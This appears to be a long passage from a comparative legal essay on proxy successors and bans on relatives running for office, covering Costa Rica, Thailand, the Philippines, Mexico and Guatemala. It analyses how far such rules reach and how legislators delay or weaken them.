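President Rodrigo Chaves of Costa Rica could not run in February 2026, because the constitution makes a former president wait eight years before standing again. His movement's candidate was Laura Fernández, who had been his minister of the presidency, the post that manages relations with the legislature. Neither the ban on relatives nor the resignation deadline barred her, because she was not related to him and had left the cabinet at the end of January 2025, a year before the vote. The deadline did bar both of his vice-presidents, who had held that office within the twelve months before the vote. The first vice-president, Stephan Brunner, left office on 6 August 2025, and the second, Mary Munive, moved up to replace him, according to the electoral tribunal's record, *Presidencia y Vicepresidencias de la República*.

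Fernández won in the first round with 48.3 per cent of the vote, on a turnout of about 66 per cent, according to Centro Gilberto Bosques' *Monitoreo electoral* (2026), an election briefing from the Mexican Senate's research centre. Three days later, Chaves swore her in again as his minister of the presidency to organise the handover. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica’s president-elect takes cabinet post to manage transition* (2026) called the move unprecedented in the country.

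On 5 May, three days before her inauguration, Fernández gave the same ministry to Chaves and also made him minister of finance and coordinator of the economic cabinet (The Tico Times, *Costa Rica’s Laura Fernández Names Rodrigo Chaves Minister of Presidency*, 2026). He had earlier said he would retire when his term ended and would not endorse anyone, according to Q Costa Rica's *Fernández takes the presidential chair with Chaves at the center* (2026), which is sharply critical of both of them.

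The appointments also give Chaves four more years of legal immunity while prosecutors and the electoral tribunal investigate him for alleged corruption, Newsday reported. He might have accepted them for that protection even if he did not want to direct his successor.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Fernández is a proxy for Chaves. He spoke more often than any other minister in the government's first fifteen press conferences, according to El Financiero's *El gabinete que se ve y el que no*. By September he was calling Fernández his boss, but she still addressed him as "president", according to the same newspaper's *Cuatro meses después, ¿qué papel ha asumido el ‘presidente’ Chaves* (2026). A finance minister with a large following would speak often in any government, and forms of address prove little. Fernández also has the constitutional power to dismiss him at any time. La Nación's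 *Presidencialismo dual* describes a dual presidency in which she has the constitutional authority and he retains political influence. A serious public disagreement between them would be better evidence, because it would show whose view prevailed.

Voters knew that Fernández stood for continuity, and nearly half of them voted for her. Anyone who calls the result an evasion of the term limit has to explain why those voters should not have had that choice. Chaves's appointment is a stronger ground for complaint. A term limit exists partly to stop the same person from staying at the centre of government, and he moved from the presidency to two of the government's most powerful ministries on the day his term ended.

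The relative ban and the deadline for ministers would have applied very differently to five successors whom presidents backed. This comparison assumes that the ban explicitly includes spouses and extends to fourth-degree relatives, and that the deadline covers ministers who served in the twelve months before the election.

| Chosen successor | Relative ban | Twelve-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Uhuru Kenyatta, Kenya, 2002 | Could run | Ineligible, as a serving minister |
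| Ilham Aliyev, Azerbaijan, 2003 | Ineligible, as the president's son | Ineligible, as prime minister |
| Dmitry Medvedev, Russia, 2008 | Could run | Ineligible, as deputy prime minister |
| Sandra Torres, Guatemala, 2011 | Ineligible, on the courts' reading | Could run, because she held no post |
| Laura Fernández, Costa Rica, 2026 | Could run | Could run, because she resigned in time |

Even with a resignation deadline, Kenyatta, Aliyev and Medvedev could all have run by resigning in time, as Fernández did. The deadline looks effective in the table because Kenya, Azerbaijan and Russia did not have one.

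### Thailand's rule against outside control

A law can forbid the behaviour that makes someone a proxy instead of restricting who can run. Sections 28 and 29 of Thailand's 2017 law on political parties prohibit non-members from dominating a party in a way that undermines its independence or that of its members, as Prachatai English explains. A party that allows this faces dissolution. The registrar of political parties collects the evidence, the Election Commission considers it, and the Constitutional Court decides.

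Thaksin Shinawatra, a billionaire and former prime minister, was the obvious person to test the rule on. The Star's *Thaksin wins big legal victory* (2024) describes him as the de facto leader of the Pheu Thai party, although he was not a member. In August 2024 the Constitutional Court removed Prime Minister Srettha Thavisin of Pheu Thai. Leaders of the coalition parties met at Thaksin's home in Bangkok, and parliament then chose his daughter, Paetongtarn, as prime minister.

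Opponents filed complaints about the meeting. Pheu Thai's secretary-general, Sorawong Thienthong, replied that the guests had gone "out of respect, not because they were being directed", as quoted in The Nation's *Pheu Thai dismisses Thaksin’s influence over govt after disbandment threat* (2025). In September 2025 the Election Commission dismissed the petition against six parties. Its investigators heard from the parties and found no evidence that any had lost the freedom to make its own decisions. The petitioners had cited a meal of instant noodles that party leaders ate with Thaksin at his house, according to The Nation's *EC rejects petition alleging Thaksin’s dominance over parties in forming government* (2025). A separate petition about his influence over Pheu Thai itself was still open.

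The commission's test is hard to meet because it requires influence so strong that a party is no longer independent. It is hardest to meet when a party is most devoted to its founder, because the party may then do what he wants without pressure and has not obviously lost its independence.

Loosening the test would be dangerous because dissolution is a severe penalty. In a 2024 case on other grounds, the Election Commission asked the Constitutional Court of Thailand to dissolve the reformist Move Forward party, take away its executives' right to stand for election, and bar them from founding or leading another party for ten years. The court dissolved the party, which had won the most seats at the previous election. If judges could dissolve a party for listening too closely to an outsider, they could cancel the choice of millions of voters on evidence as weak as a shared dinner.

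The penalty also attracts complaints. Bangkok Post's *Dozens of complaints against Pheu Thai dismissed* reported that the Election Commission had received 160 petitions to dissolve parties, and had rejected almost 50 of the 53 against Pheu Thai. Thairath Online's *Petitioners to Dissolve Prachachon Party Testify to Election Commission* (2026) reported that in April 2026 petitioners used the domination argument against Pheu Thai's rival, the People's Party, over the role of the former MP Panika Wanich.

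The rule would not cover most proxies elsewhere, since it applies only to people outside the party. A former president who stays on as party leader can lawfully direct the party's ministers. An ordinary ban on relatives would not have stopped Paetongtarn either, because her father had last been prime minister in 2006.

### Asking who gives the instructions

Company law has dealt with hidden control for much longer. A businessman who wants to avoid a director's duties can put his nephew on the board and tell him how to vote. Britain's Companies Act 2006 therefore applies many of those duties to "shadow directors", people whose instructions the directors are accustomed to following. Someone who only gives professional advice, such as the company's solicitor, does not count as a shadow director.

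The test depends on a pattern of conduct. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, the Court of Appeal held that the directors need not be puppets and that the influence need not cover everything the company does. Suppose a former president recommends twenty people to his successor for senior posts in a year, and she appoints nineteen. That would suggest a habit of following his instructions, whereas a single phone call after an earthquake to suggest an experienced engineer would not.

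British courts also recognise the *de facto* director, who acts as a director without being appointed. The term fits Torres better than "shadow director" because she ran the programmes herself. A similar rule for governments would have removed her excuse that she was not a public official.

Both tests put the burden on the person with real power, without removing the nephew from the board or shutting down the company. Thailand's law, by contrast, punishes the party and its voters. If a former president directs ministers, a constitution could likewise require him to declare his assets, avoid conflicts of interest and answer in court for the decisions he controls.

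But an official who must decide in June whether a candidate may stand in September can't use the tests, because nobody can show that a successor is accustomed to following instructions until she has been in office for some time.

Evidence that a successor is a proxy is also hard to get. Courts often examine shadow directors after a company has failed, when a liquidator has its files and a reason to pursue whoever ran it. But a government keeps its own files, and a successor who is a proxy will not hand over her messages from the former president. Investigators may have to wait until another party wins power.

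Party politics also makes the line harder to draw. A company's directors should use their own judgment, so a habit of obeying an outsider is suspicious, but a president who regularly follows her party's decisions may be keeping her promises to voters. A version of the test for public office would therefore need an exception for open party decisions, and a former president who chairs the party would try to use that exception for his own instructions.

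### Would a ban on allies be a ban on parties?

Any general ban on allies would have to exclude people who served in the president's government, belong to the president's party or support the same programme. These groups include almost everyone the governing party could nominate. The ban would therefore leave the governing party's supporters without a candidate at every election, as Torres's exclusion left her party's supporters in 2011.

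A ban on allies would also probably not meet the conditions the Inter-American Court set out in 2021, because a word such as "ally" does not tell candidates in advance whether they can run. Indonesia's judges rejected the phrase "conflict of interest" partly for that reason.

Party membership is a clearer criterion, since parties keep lists of members. But a rule that stopped the president's party from nominating a successor would still exclude every independent-minded member, and the president could evade it by changing parties. In Costa Rica, Chaves won in 2022 as the candidate of the Social Democratic Progress Party, so the rule would not have barred Fernández, who ran for the Sovereign People's Party (TSE, *Presidencia y Vicepresidencias de la República*, 2026).

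The objection to banning allies is convincing, but the law can still regulate what the outgoing president and the candidate do. It can forbid ministries to campaign, require officials to resign before they run, and hold people who hold no office responsible for the government work they direct. Anyone can obey these rules and remain the president's friend. The rules are hard to enforce, however, because the officials who would have to investigate often owe their jobs to the incumbent.

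Another fixed rule would be easier to enforce. A constitution could bar whoever held the presidency in one term from any ministerial or other appointed executive post in the next. This would restrict one person for a few years, leave every ally free to stand, and require no judgment about anyone's loyalty. It would have kept Chaves from becoming minister of finance and, if the Russian authorities had been willing to enforce it, Putin from becoming prime minister in 2008.

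The rule may deprive a country of an experienced minister who had no wish to dominate anyone. A former president could also still give orders from outside the government. But he would have no ministry to run and no ministerial immunity, and his successor could ignore him more easily.

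## Getting a ban passed by the politicians it would bind

Any ban on relatives has to pass a legislature, and many legislators have relatives in politics. A senator who votes for the ban may end her brother's career or her own. In the Philippines, eight in ten district representatives belonged to political dynasties in October 2024 (Latoza and Miranda, *8 in every 10 district reps belong to dynasties*, 2024).

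Legislators seldom reject such a ban outright, because voting openly to keep power in the family looks bad. Instead, they can accept the principle and delay the part that would affect them. The Philippine constitution has prohibited political dynasties since 1987 but leaves it to Congress to define them, and Congress has not passed a general law to do so. Mexico wrote a detailed ban into its constitution in 2025 but delayed it until 2030, after the elections in which several prominent relatives hoped to run.

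### A prohibition without a definition

An appointed commission drafted the Philippine constitution in 1986, months after the fall of President Ferdinand Marcos. His wife, Imelda, had governed Metro Manila and sat in his cabinet, and his son had governed the family's home province. One commissioner, José Nolledo, argued for a ban because relatives of powerful officials start with advantages that poorer candidates can't match. Another, Christian Monsod, objected that it would restrict voters' choice.

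The commission's text partly satisfied both sides. Article II, section 26 requires the state to guarantee equal access to public service and to prohibit political dynasties "as may be defined by law". This gave Nolledo's side the prohibition but left Congress to define what counts as a political dynasty.

Because of those last six words, Philippine courts have not treated the section as self-executing, that is, as a provision they can apply without a further statute. Guatemala's article 186 is self-executing. It specifies the degrees of kinship and the office, so officials could apply it to Sandra Torres directly. To apply section 26 to a governor's nephew, a Philippine election officer would have to decide, without guidance from the constitution, whether nephews count, whether the ban covers relatives who serve together or only those who succeed each other, and whether it extends beyond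 the province.

For decades this left opponents of dynasties without a way to put the ban into effect. *Political dynasties and their Constitutional prohibition* (Tirol, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court invariably dismissed the earlier petitions because the clause needed a statute and nobody could compel Congress to pass one. Congress did not pass the bills proposed to it. One from 2005 would have barred an incumbent's relatives from running in a city or province where the incumbent was also running (Senate of the Philippines, *An Act Prohibiting the Establishment of Political Dynasties*, 2005). Another went to a House committee on 1 August 2022 and has been listed as pending there since (Senate of the Philippines, *An Act Prohibiting the Establishment of Political Dynasties*, 2022).

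Congress did pass one narrow ban, in a law on youth councils that took effect in 2016. These councils represent young people in each *barangay*, the smallest unit of local government, and their candidates must be 18 to 24 years old. A candidate cannot be related within the second degree, by blood or marriage, to a serving national official or to a serving elected official in the area.

Election officials have enforced the youth-council rule. The Supreme Court upheld their decision to cancel Merson Calubag's candidacy for a council seat in Surigao del Norte, and called the present extent of political dynasties an "affront to the Constitution". So the country's officials can apply a kinship test once a statute sets one. But the legislators who wrote this test were too old for it to apply to them, and at most it could keep their children from starting in politics on a youth council.

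### The Supreme Court orders Congress to act

In September 2026 the Supreme Court changed its position and ruled unanimously, on petitions filed in 2025, that Congress's 39-year failure to pass a law was a "grave abuse of discretion" (Interaksyon 2026, *Cardinal urges Congress to pass anti-dynasty law after SC ruling*). It issued a writ of mandamus, an order to carry out a legal duty, to both chambers (Galvez 2026, *SC directs Congress*).

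This was unusual, since courts normally let legislators decide whether to legislate. But the 1987 constitution expressly allows judges to correct a grave abuse of discretion by any branch of government, as the Inquirer column *Quixotic chances of anti-dynasty petitions* explained the year before. The column also argued that the phrase "as may be defined by law" reinforced Congress's obligation instead of weakening it.

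The court agreed. *高院指示國會：通過反王朝法* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language Manila newspaper 菲律宾商报, gives the fullest account of its reasoning. The judges read the word "shall" as a command that lets Congress define a dynasty and decide how far the ban extends, but requires it to pass a ban. They acknowledged that the separation of powers ordinarily prevents them from ordering a discretionary act, but made an exception because the abuse was so clear. Although the constitution sets no deadline, they held that Congress could not wait forever.

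Congress could not rely on the youth-council law either. The judges found that this law, like the electoral and local-government codes for the Bangsamoro region in the south, covered only narrow sectors, while the constitution refers to public service in general.

But the court refused to order the election commission to write its own rules and disqualify members of dynasties. The clause is therefore still not self-executing. Judges will now recognise that it gives Congress a duty, but it does not make any candidate ineligible.

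The order will also be hard to enforce. The court told Congress to act "with utmost urgency" and "at the earliest opportunity", but neither phrase sets a deadline, so it would be hard to show that Congress had disobeyed. One group of petitioners, led by the coalition 1Sambayan, had asked the judges to hold Congress in contempt if it passed no law within a year, according to the Manila Bulletin. That threat would be awkward to carry out against more than three hundred elected legislators, and even if it made them pass a law, the law could be weak.

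The more practical deadline is October 2027, when candidates would usually register for the May 2028 national election. A later law would leave the country's political families free to run for another three or six years.

### What the House was willing to pass

The House of Representatives had already approved a bill by the time of the ruling. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., himself a former president's son, had asked for one in December 2025 at a meeting of the Legislative-Executive Development Advisory Council, where the president and congressional leaders agree on priorities. Marcos's son Sandro, the House majority leader, and Speaker Faustino Dy III then filed House Bill 6771, and senators filed six bills of their own (Manhit 2026, *Who's afraid of anti-political dynasty legislation?*).

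The House had at least 24 proposals, covering relatives from the second degree to the fourth, according to GMA News' *Anti-dynasty ban up to second degree kin gains support in House*. A committee merged 17 of them into House Bill 8389. Only one earlier anti-dynasty bill had reached the floor since 1987, according to GMA News' *Anti-dynasty bill sponsored in House plenary for 2nd time*. The House passed House Bill 8389 on 3 June 2026 by 267 votes to 20, with seven abstentions.

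House Bill 8389 would bar spouses and relatives within the second degree from holding elected office at the same time in the same jurisdiction (Magbanua, 2026, *Rep. Ortega calls House anti-dynasty bill ‘most realistic’ version*), but it would not stop one relative from succeeding another. It would also require candidates to make sworn statements and give the election commission 90 days to write detailed rules (Manila Bulletin, 2026, *Proposed Anti-Political Dynasty Law gets penultimate House nod*).

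Other bills had gone further. An earlier one in the Philippine Senate's records also stopped at the second degree, but it covered relatives who ran "to succeed or replace the incumbent" as well as those who served alongside. Two bills from the left-wing Makabayan bloc extended both prohibitions to the fourth degree, but the House left these two bills out of the merged bill, the news site Bulatlat reported.

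| Proposal | Relatives covered | Holding office together | Succeeding a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Senate bill | Spouse and second degree | Barred | Barred |
| Makabayan bills | Fourth degree | Barred | Barred |
| House Bill 8389 | Spouse and second degree | Barred in the same jurisdiction | Allowed |

Suppose a provincial governor is in her last permitted term. Her son wants to succeed her, her sister wants to be vice-governor while the governor is still in office, and her first cousin wants to succeed her if the son does not. The Makabayan bills would stop all three, the earlier Senate bill would stop the son and the sister, and House Bill 8389 would stop only the sister.

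The omission matters because Philippine governors and mayors can serve three consecutive three-year terms and then return after a break. Under the House bill, a mother could govern for nine years, hand the province to her son for nine, and then take it back. The family would have to give up the vice-governorship, which is a real loss for families that hold several posts at once. But it could keep the most powerful post indefinitely, as it can under the current term limits.

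Critics therefore called the bill worse than nothing. Carlos Isagani Zarate, a former congressman, told Bulatlat that it was a "Dynasty Preservation Act". Business and civic groups also warned that it could strengthen dynasties (Virata, 2026, *Business groups reject anti-dynasty bill*). The danger is that Congress could present a weak definition as fulfilling its constitutional duty. Opponents of dynasties could then no longer ask the court to order a law, and would have to persuade it that the existing one was too weak. The bill itself would give families no new powers, since the law already allows relatives to serve together and to succeed each other.

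### Was this the most that could pass?

Sandro Marcos said he would be "an idiot" to deny coming from a dynasty himself, and that the bill was "the limit as to the support that we could garner" (quoted in Orcullo 2026, *Sandro*). He presented it as a way to restart a stalled debate and expected the Senate to write its own version. Paolo Ortega, a deputy speaker, called it the most realistic bill but acknowledged that the House had trimmed some provisions.

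The vote makes this explanation less convincing. An ordinary bill needs only a majority of the members voting, and 267 of the 294 who took part supported this one. It could have lost more than a hundred supporters and still passed, so the leadership had some room for a stronger text. It is hard to say how much, because a ban on succession would have threatened the plans of most district representatives, and their support might have collapsed.

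The better argument for a weak law is that Congress can strengthen it later, once officials have shown that it works. The youth-council law is the only test of that idea so far. Officials have applied it for years, but that has not led Congress to extend the rule to its own members.

The Senate has an additional reason to hesitate, because the House bill would stop siblings from serving there together. Senators represent the whole country, so they all share one jurisdiction. *House Bill 8389 could reshape Senate amid criticism of being ‘pro-dynasty’* (Divina, 2026) reports that the chamber included four sets of siblings in March 2026. At least eight of the 24 senators therefore had a brother or sister sitting with them. House members kept the practice most useful to local families, since their bill would still allow a governor's son to replace his mother.

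In early September 2026, senators unanimously passed a bill to bar officials' relatives, up to the fourth degree, from winning government contracts (Oliquino 2026, *Senate OKs bill disqualifying public officials' relatives from joining, securing gov't contracts*), so they did not object to kinship rules in general. The wider limit is easier to justify for contracts, because losing a sale harms a contractor less than being barred from standing for election harms a citizen. But senators who voted for the bill can hardly argue that a fourth-degree rule is too complicated for officials to apply. The bill, which followed a scandal over flood-control projects, also shows that a scandal can lead senators to pass a strict rule quickly when the burden falls mainly on people outside the chamber.

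The list of priority bills that the advisory council LEDAC (2026) published in August included the anti-dynasty law, but the Senate version was still pending in mid-September. Cardinal Pablo Virgilio David asked what happens when legislators have "a personal interest in not making" the law, and the country's Catholic bishops were still calling for it on 25 September, as reported in Interaksyon's *CBCP calls for anti-dynasty law* (2026).

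### Mexico's ban, postponed to 2030

Mexico's reform is more specific than the vague Philippine clause. It amends the constitution to bar candidates for president, governor, legislator or mayor from directly succeeding a relative in the post. President Claudia Sheinbaum proposed it in February 2025, along with an end to the consecutive re-election of legislators and mayors, and the official gazette published the decree on 1 April.

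The decree disqualifies anyone who has, or has had in the three years before election day, any of these ties to the current officeholder: marriage, cohabitation or a *de facto* union; kinship by blood or adoption, without limit in the direct line and to the fourth degree among collateral relatives; or kinship by marriage to the second degree. This is as wide as the Central American bans, and it covers unmarried partners, whom most of those bans don't mention.

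The three-year period deals with late divorces by a fixed rule, as Brazil's courts do. It covers a mayor's entire three-year term. But a governor serves six years, so a couple who divorced in the first half of the term would escape the ban unless a court found that they were still living together.

The Mexican reform applies to succession but allows relatives to hold different offices at the same time. A governor's brother can sit in the Senate during the governor's term but can't run to replace the governor when it ends. House Bill 8389 takes nearly the opposite approach. The Mexican approach protects a term limit better, because the family has to give up the post when the incumbent does.

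Sheinbaum wanted the ban on relatives to apply from the June 2027 elections, but the Senate changed the date to 2030. Amending the constitution requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, and Sheinbaum's party, Morena, did not have that many senators without its allies. The Green Party, one of those allies, wanted the delay, and Morena's senators agreed to it. Sheinbaum said she would have preferred the earlier date.

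Three senators had the most to gain from escaping the ban. Ruth González, of the Green Party, is the wife of Ricardo Gallardo, the governor of San Luis Potosí. Félix Salgado Macedonio, of Morena, is the father of Evelyn Salgado, the governor of Guerrero. Saúl Monreal, also of Morena, is the brother of the governor of Zacatecas. All three states elect new governors in 2027, and journalists were already discussing the senators as candidates.

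The delay made no difference to the presidency, because the next presidential election is in 2030 anyway. But the governors elected in San Luis Potosí and Guerrero in 2027 will normally serve six-year terms, so the three-year delay means the ban will not affect the choice of governor in either state until 2033.

Gallardo can never be governor again, because Mexico's constitution bars elected governors from the same office for life. If his wife succeeded him, the family could hold the post for twelve years in a row. In Guerrero, Félix Salgado's daughter has already taken his place once. He was Morena's candidate for governor in 2021 until the electoral authorities cancelled his candidacy over unreported pre-campaign spending, and she ran instead and won.

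### A party rule for 2027

Morena responded to the delay by adopting its own rule against nominating relatives to succeed officeholders, starting in 2027. As written, the rule excludes Salgado in Guerrero and Monreal in Zacatecas, although the constitution does not yet bar them.

An advantage of a party rule is that a party can adopt it without asking its allies or opponents. Morena's rule also weakens the case for delaying the constitutional ban. If Morena could tell its politicians in 2025 that its rule would apply in 2027, the constitutional ban could have applied in 2027 too.

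But the rule binds only Morena. The Green Party can still nominate González in San Luis Potosí, and the constitution doesn't prevent her from running. Morena could then support an ally's candidate whom its own rule would have excluded, or oppose her and strain the alliance. A Morena politician excluded in another state could seek the nomination of an allied party. This would be substitution in reverse, because the family would keep its candidate and change parties.

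Enforcement is also up to party leaders, who have a reason to find an exception if polls show that a governor's father is their strongest candidate. An excluded rival would have to complain to the party first. A relative barred by the rule might also challenge it, by arguing that a party can't take away a right that the constitution expressly leaves in place until 2030.

The problem is most widespread in local government, where national party leaders can watch individual nominations less closely. All 125 municipalities in the State of Mexico, which surrounds much of the capital, elect mayors in 2027. Under the constitution, any serving mayor there can still put forward a spouse. Morena's rule covers only spouses seeking its nomination, so a mayor's wife can run for another party, or for a local alliance in which another party formally chooses the candidate.

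### Leaving it to a statute or to a date

The two kinds of delay differ mainly in what happens if legislators do nothing. The Philippines will still have no ban, so legislators who prefer that can simply let bills sit in committee. Mexico's ban will take effect in 2030 unless its opponents propose another constitutional amendment, defend it in public and win the support of two-thirds of both chambers and a majority of the state legislatures.

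Philippine legislators can still bargain over which relatives a ban should cover and whether it should cover succession at all. Mexico settled those questions in 2025, when many legislators could accept a strict rule because it would not apply to them for years. Delaying when a ban takes effect can thus make a wider ban possible, while leaving its scope to a later statute tends to narrow it, because the legislators who write the statute know exactly whom it will affect.

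Mexico's approach is therefore much better than the other, but it is not secure. The parties that agreed to move the date once could do so again, particularly if they still hold the necessary majorities as 2030 approaches and more of their members have spouses waiting to run.

Drafters who can't agree on a definition can still avoid the Philippine outcome by including a temporary one. The clause could bar an incumbent's spouse and relatives to the second degree "until Congress provides otherwise". Legislators who disliked this would have to pass a law to change it, and the ban would apply until they did. The Philippine commission used this technique for the seats in Congress it reserved for groups such as workers and farmers. It let the president fill them by appointment until Congress passed a law on how to choose the members.

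A temporary definition also helps the courts, because judges could apply it to the next candidate. Philippine judges had no such definition, so they waited 39 years and then could only order Congress to write one. Congress might replace the temporary definition with a weaker one. A drafter can reduce that risk by allowing Congress to add relatives to the definition but not to remove any.

Voters may be able to bypass the legislature. The Philippine constitution allows citizens to propose a statute by petition if ten per cent of registered voters sign, including at least three per cent in every legislative district. That now means nearly seven million signatures, many of them from districts where a dynasty controls the municipal government, so only a very large campaign could realistically succeed.

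### Does a delay avoid targeting individuals?

Legislators can offer a respectable reason for postponing a ban. If it applied at once, it would exclude identifiable people and seem designed to target them. Nicaragua's 1995 clause had this fault, since the assembly seems to have aimed it at one man, the president's son-in-law. A ban that starts later applies to people who are not yet known, and legislators are more likely to write a fair rule when they can't tell whether it will help or hurt them.

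This is a good argument for some delay, but it doesn't fit Mexico well, because the reform was a general rule rather than an attack on particular people. It covered every governorship, legislative seat and town hall in the country, and 17 states elect governors in 2027. González, Salgado and Monreal were the best-known people it would have affected, but they belong to two parties and would have been a small minority of those excluded.

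The three senators didn't need more time either. A minister facing a resignation deadline can use extra time to become eligible, but a governor's wife can't, unless she divorces early enough to evade the ban. Otherwise, notice only gives her time to make other plans, and a 2027 start would have given her more than two years. No party had nominated anyone when Sheinbaum made the proposal.

A delay can also be aimed at particular people. When legislators know who will run in the next election and set the ban to begin just after it, they are choosing to let those candidates run. The Mexican Senate postponed the proposed starting date until after the one election in which its own members had an immediate interest. Whatever each senator intended, the delay helped González and Salgado as much as an exemption naming them would have.

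A delay protects against targeting only if legislators set it before they can tell who will gain or lose. One way to do this is to apply the ban only to relatives of people elected after it takes effect, instead of starting it for everyone on a fixed date. Every future governor would then know the rule on taking office, and no family could complain that it had changed mid-term. In Mexico, this would still have let González and Salgado run in 2027, because Gallardo and Evelyn Salgado were elected in 2021. But it would have barred relatives of the mayors elected in June 2027 from succeeding them at the next election.

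That would be a principled compromise for a legislature that will not bind its present members. If there are enough votes to apply a ban at the next election, as there might have been in Mexico had the opposition supported the earlier date, it is better to apply it to everyone at once. This is slightly unfair to a few ambitious relatives, but they can run after someone else has held the post for a term.

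## Keeping a ban enforced when rulers can change the law or the judges

A ban that has passed the legislature can still fail if the people who apply it answer to the family it is meant to exclude. The bans in Guatemala and Nicaragua both covered a president's relatives to the fourth degree by blood and the second by marriage, and neither named spouses. Guatemala's courts kept Sandra Torres off the ballot in 2011, but Nicaragua's electoral council registered Rosario Murillo, the wife of President Daniel Ortega, as a candidate for vice-president in 2016.

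Guatemala's courts have not been consistent either. Article 186 of the constitution also bars coup leaders and their relatives. Although its wording did not change between 1990 and 2023, judges used it in that period to exclude a former dictator and later let him run, then excluded his daughter and later let her run.

### A former dictator barred in 1990

General Efraín Ríos Montt came to power in a military coup on 23 March 1982 and governed until his defence minister overthrew him in August 1983. An elected assembly wrote Guatemala's current constitution in 1985. Article 186(a) bars anyone who leads a coup, or becomes head of government as a result of one, from the presidency. Ríos Montt nevertheless tried to run in 1990.

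Congress had already asked the Constitutional Court whether the ban covered him, and the judges had replied that it was categorical and permanent. In August 1990 the Citizens' Registry refused to register him and the 70 other candidates on his slate. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 12 October, and the Constitutional Court also ruled against him a week later, about three weeks before the election. The IACHR's *Report Nº 30/93* (1993) describes these events and the courts' reasons.

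Ríos Montt mainly argued that applying the ban to him was retroactive. The constitution took effect in January 1986, almost four years after the coup, and its article 15 forbids retroactive laws except where they favour a defendant in a criminal case. The Supreme Court called this a "deferred application" of the constitution, not a retroactive one. The judges were deciding who could stand in 1990, and a rule about a future election can take account of what candidates did before the rule existed. Ríos Montt also relied on an amnesty, but the courts held that it covered crimes he might have committed, not the fact that he had become head of state through a coup.

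When Efraín Ríos Montt complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR), it noted against his case that Guatemalan constitutions had excluded coup leaders from the presidency since early in the twentieth century. In 1923 the five Central American states had also agreed not to recognise governments headed by coup leaders or their blood relatives. He therefore had good reason to know in 1982 that heading such a government might bar him from the presidency. The Commission also noted that some countries permanently bar elected presidents from returning to office, so if a lifetime ban on coup leaders were unlawful, people who had overthrown a government would have more rights than people who had won an election.

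Five bodies each appoint one regular judge and one alternate to the Constitutional Court: the Supreme Court, Congress, the president with the cabinet, the governing council of the public University of San Carlos, and the bar association. All ten judges serve the same five-year term. The judges who ruled in 1990 had taken office in 1986, before Ríos Montt's party held any seats in Congress.

### The same man allowed to run in 2003

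The courts barred Ríos Montt again in 1995. UN News' *Guatemala court decision on former leader accused of rights abuses concerns UN* quotes a UN expert who attributed that decision to the Constitutional Court. According to the US Embassy Guatemala cable *Constitutional Court Declares Rios Montt Eligible to Run for President* (2003), the Supreme Court made the decision and the case went no further. The cable is more likely to be right because it explicitly distinguishes between the two courts.

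By 2003 Ríos Montt's party, the Guatemalan Republican Front (FRG), held the presidency, and he was president of Congress. The registry again refused his candidacy. The electoral tribunal upheld the refusal by three votes to two, according to the US Embassy Guatemala's *Electoral Tribunal Upholds Bar Against Rios Montt* (2003), and on 5 July the Supreme Court also ruled against him. The only Supreme Court judge to side with him was an acknowledged FRG sympathiser, according to LatinNews' *Rios Montt bets on constitutional court* (2003). Ríos Montt was not worried, telling journalists, "In the constitutional court we stand 4:3."

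On 14 July the Constitutional Court voted four to three to order the tribunal to register Ríos Montt, as he had expected. His lawyers had again argued that a constitution written in 1985 could not apply to a coup in 1982, and this time the majority agreed. LatinNews' *Guatemala court allows Rios Montt to run* called this a strict reading of the constitution. That reading is possible, since the assembly could have meant to deter future coups. But the court had rejected the same argument from him before, and it should have explained to the public what had changed.

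The most obvious change was in the judges. The court's president, Guillermo Ruiz Wong, had been interior minister for the first six months of the FRG government, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Attacks on Justice* (2005). The rules also required the court to add two alternates, drawn by lot, to its five regular judges for the case. LatinNews reported that the court picked them in a closed session and that both were pro-government. Two regular judges and three alternates then asked to withdraw, saying that the selection had made the proceedings suspect, but Ruiz refused their requests.

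If those three were the only independent alternates among the five, a fair draw would have picked the two pro-government alternates one time in ten. That does not prove anyone cheated, but nobody outside the room could check the draw. The panel may also have changed before the vote, because one of the dissenting judges, Rohrmoser Valdeavellano, later named an alternate among the three who voted against Ríos Montt. In *De cómo viví el “jueves negro”* (2020), the judge also recalls that another alternate was giving Ríos Montt legal advice.

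The Supreme Court then issued another order against the candidacy, and Ríos Montt warned that his supporters might protest. On 24 July demonstrators, many carrying guns or machetes, surrounded both courts and the homes of judges who had voted against him. The security forces did not intervene. A journalist died, apparently of a heart attack, after demonstrators attacked the press. Rohrmoser Valdeavellano left his neighbourhood by helicopter while his family escaped over garden walls. The protests stopped when Ríos Montt told people to go home.

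In August the Constitutional Court rejected a last challenge from a group of lawyers, and Ríos Montt stood in November, finishing third. According to Rohrmoser Valdeavellano, the court later removed the 2003 judgment from its case law. This corrected the precedent, but only after the judgment had let him run. Had Ríos Montt won, judges would have had to repudiate the ruling while he was president.

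### His daughter, barred in 2019 and registered in 2023

Article 186(c) extends the ban to coup leaders' relatives, within the same degrees of kinship as for a president's relatives. Ríos Montt's daughter Zury Ríos was fourteen when he took power. She ran for president in 2015 with the Supreme Court's approval and lost. In 2019 she tried again, and polls put her among the top three candidates.

The IACHR's *Report No. 61/22* (2022) gives her petition's account of what followed. The registry refused to register her on 28 January, and the electoral tribunal agreed on 1 February. The Supreme Court ordered her registration on 13 February, the Constitutional Court cancelled that order on 12 March, and the Supreme Court ruled for her again on 20 March. On 13 May, 34 days before the election, the Constitutional Court removed her for good. It held that the constitution bars close relatives of coup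 leaders from the presidency, according to MercoPress' *Guatemala constitutional court bars presidential candidate* (2019).

Ríos argued that the court had departed from its own 1989 opinion. She said that opinion held that the rule could not apply to relatives forever, because that would punish them for someone else's acts. Her father had said the court's opinion made the ban permanent. They could both be right, since he was complaining about the ban on coup leaders and she was complaining about the ban on their families.

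Article 186(c) supported the judges, because it covers coup leaders' relatives and sets no end date. But the usual reasons for a relative ban did not apply to her. Her father had last governed the country in 1983 and had died in April 2018, so she could not be his proxy, and his time as head of state gave her no government staff or money in 2019. The remaining reason was deterrence, since an officer planning a coup might hesitate if it would bar his children from the presidency. That is a weak reason to exclude someone for life over a coup that happened when she was fourteen, and a lifetime ban on relatives would be hard to defend under the Inter-American Court's proportionality test.

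The judges who barred Ríos had taken office in 2016, and a majority of them had repeatedly ruled against the sitting president, Jimmy Morales. In April 2021 they were replaced by a new court that included Roberto Molina Barreto, her running mate in 2019.

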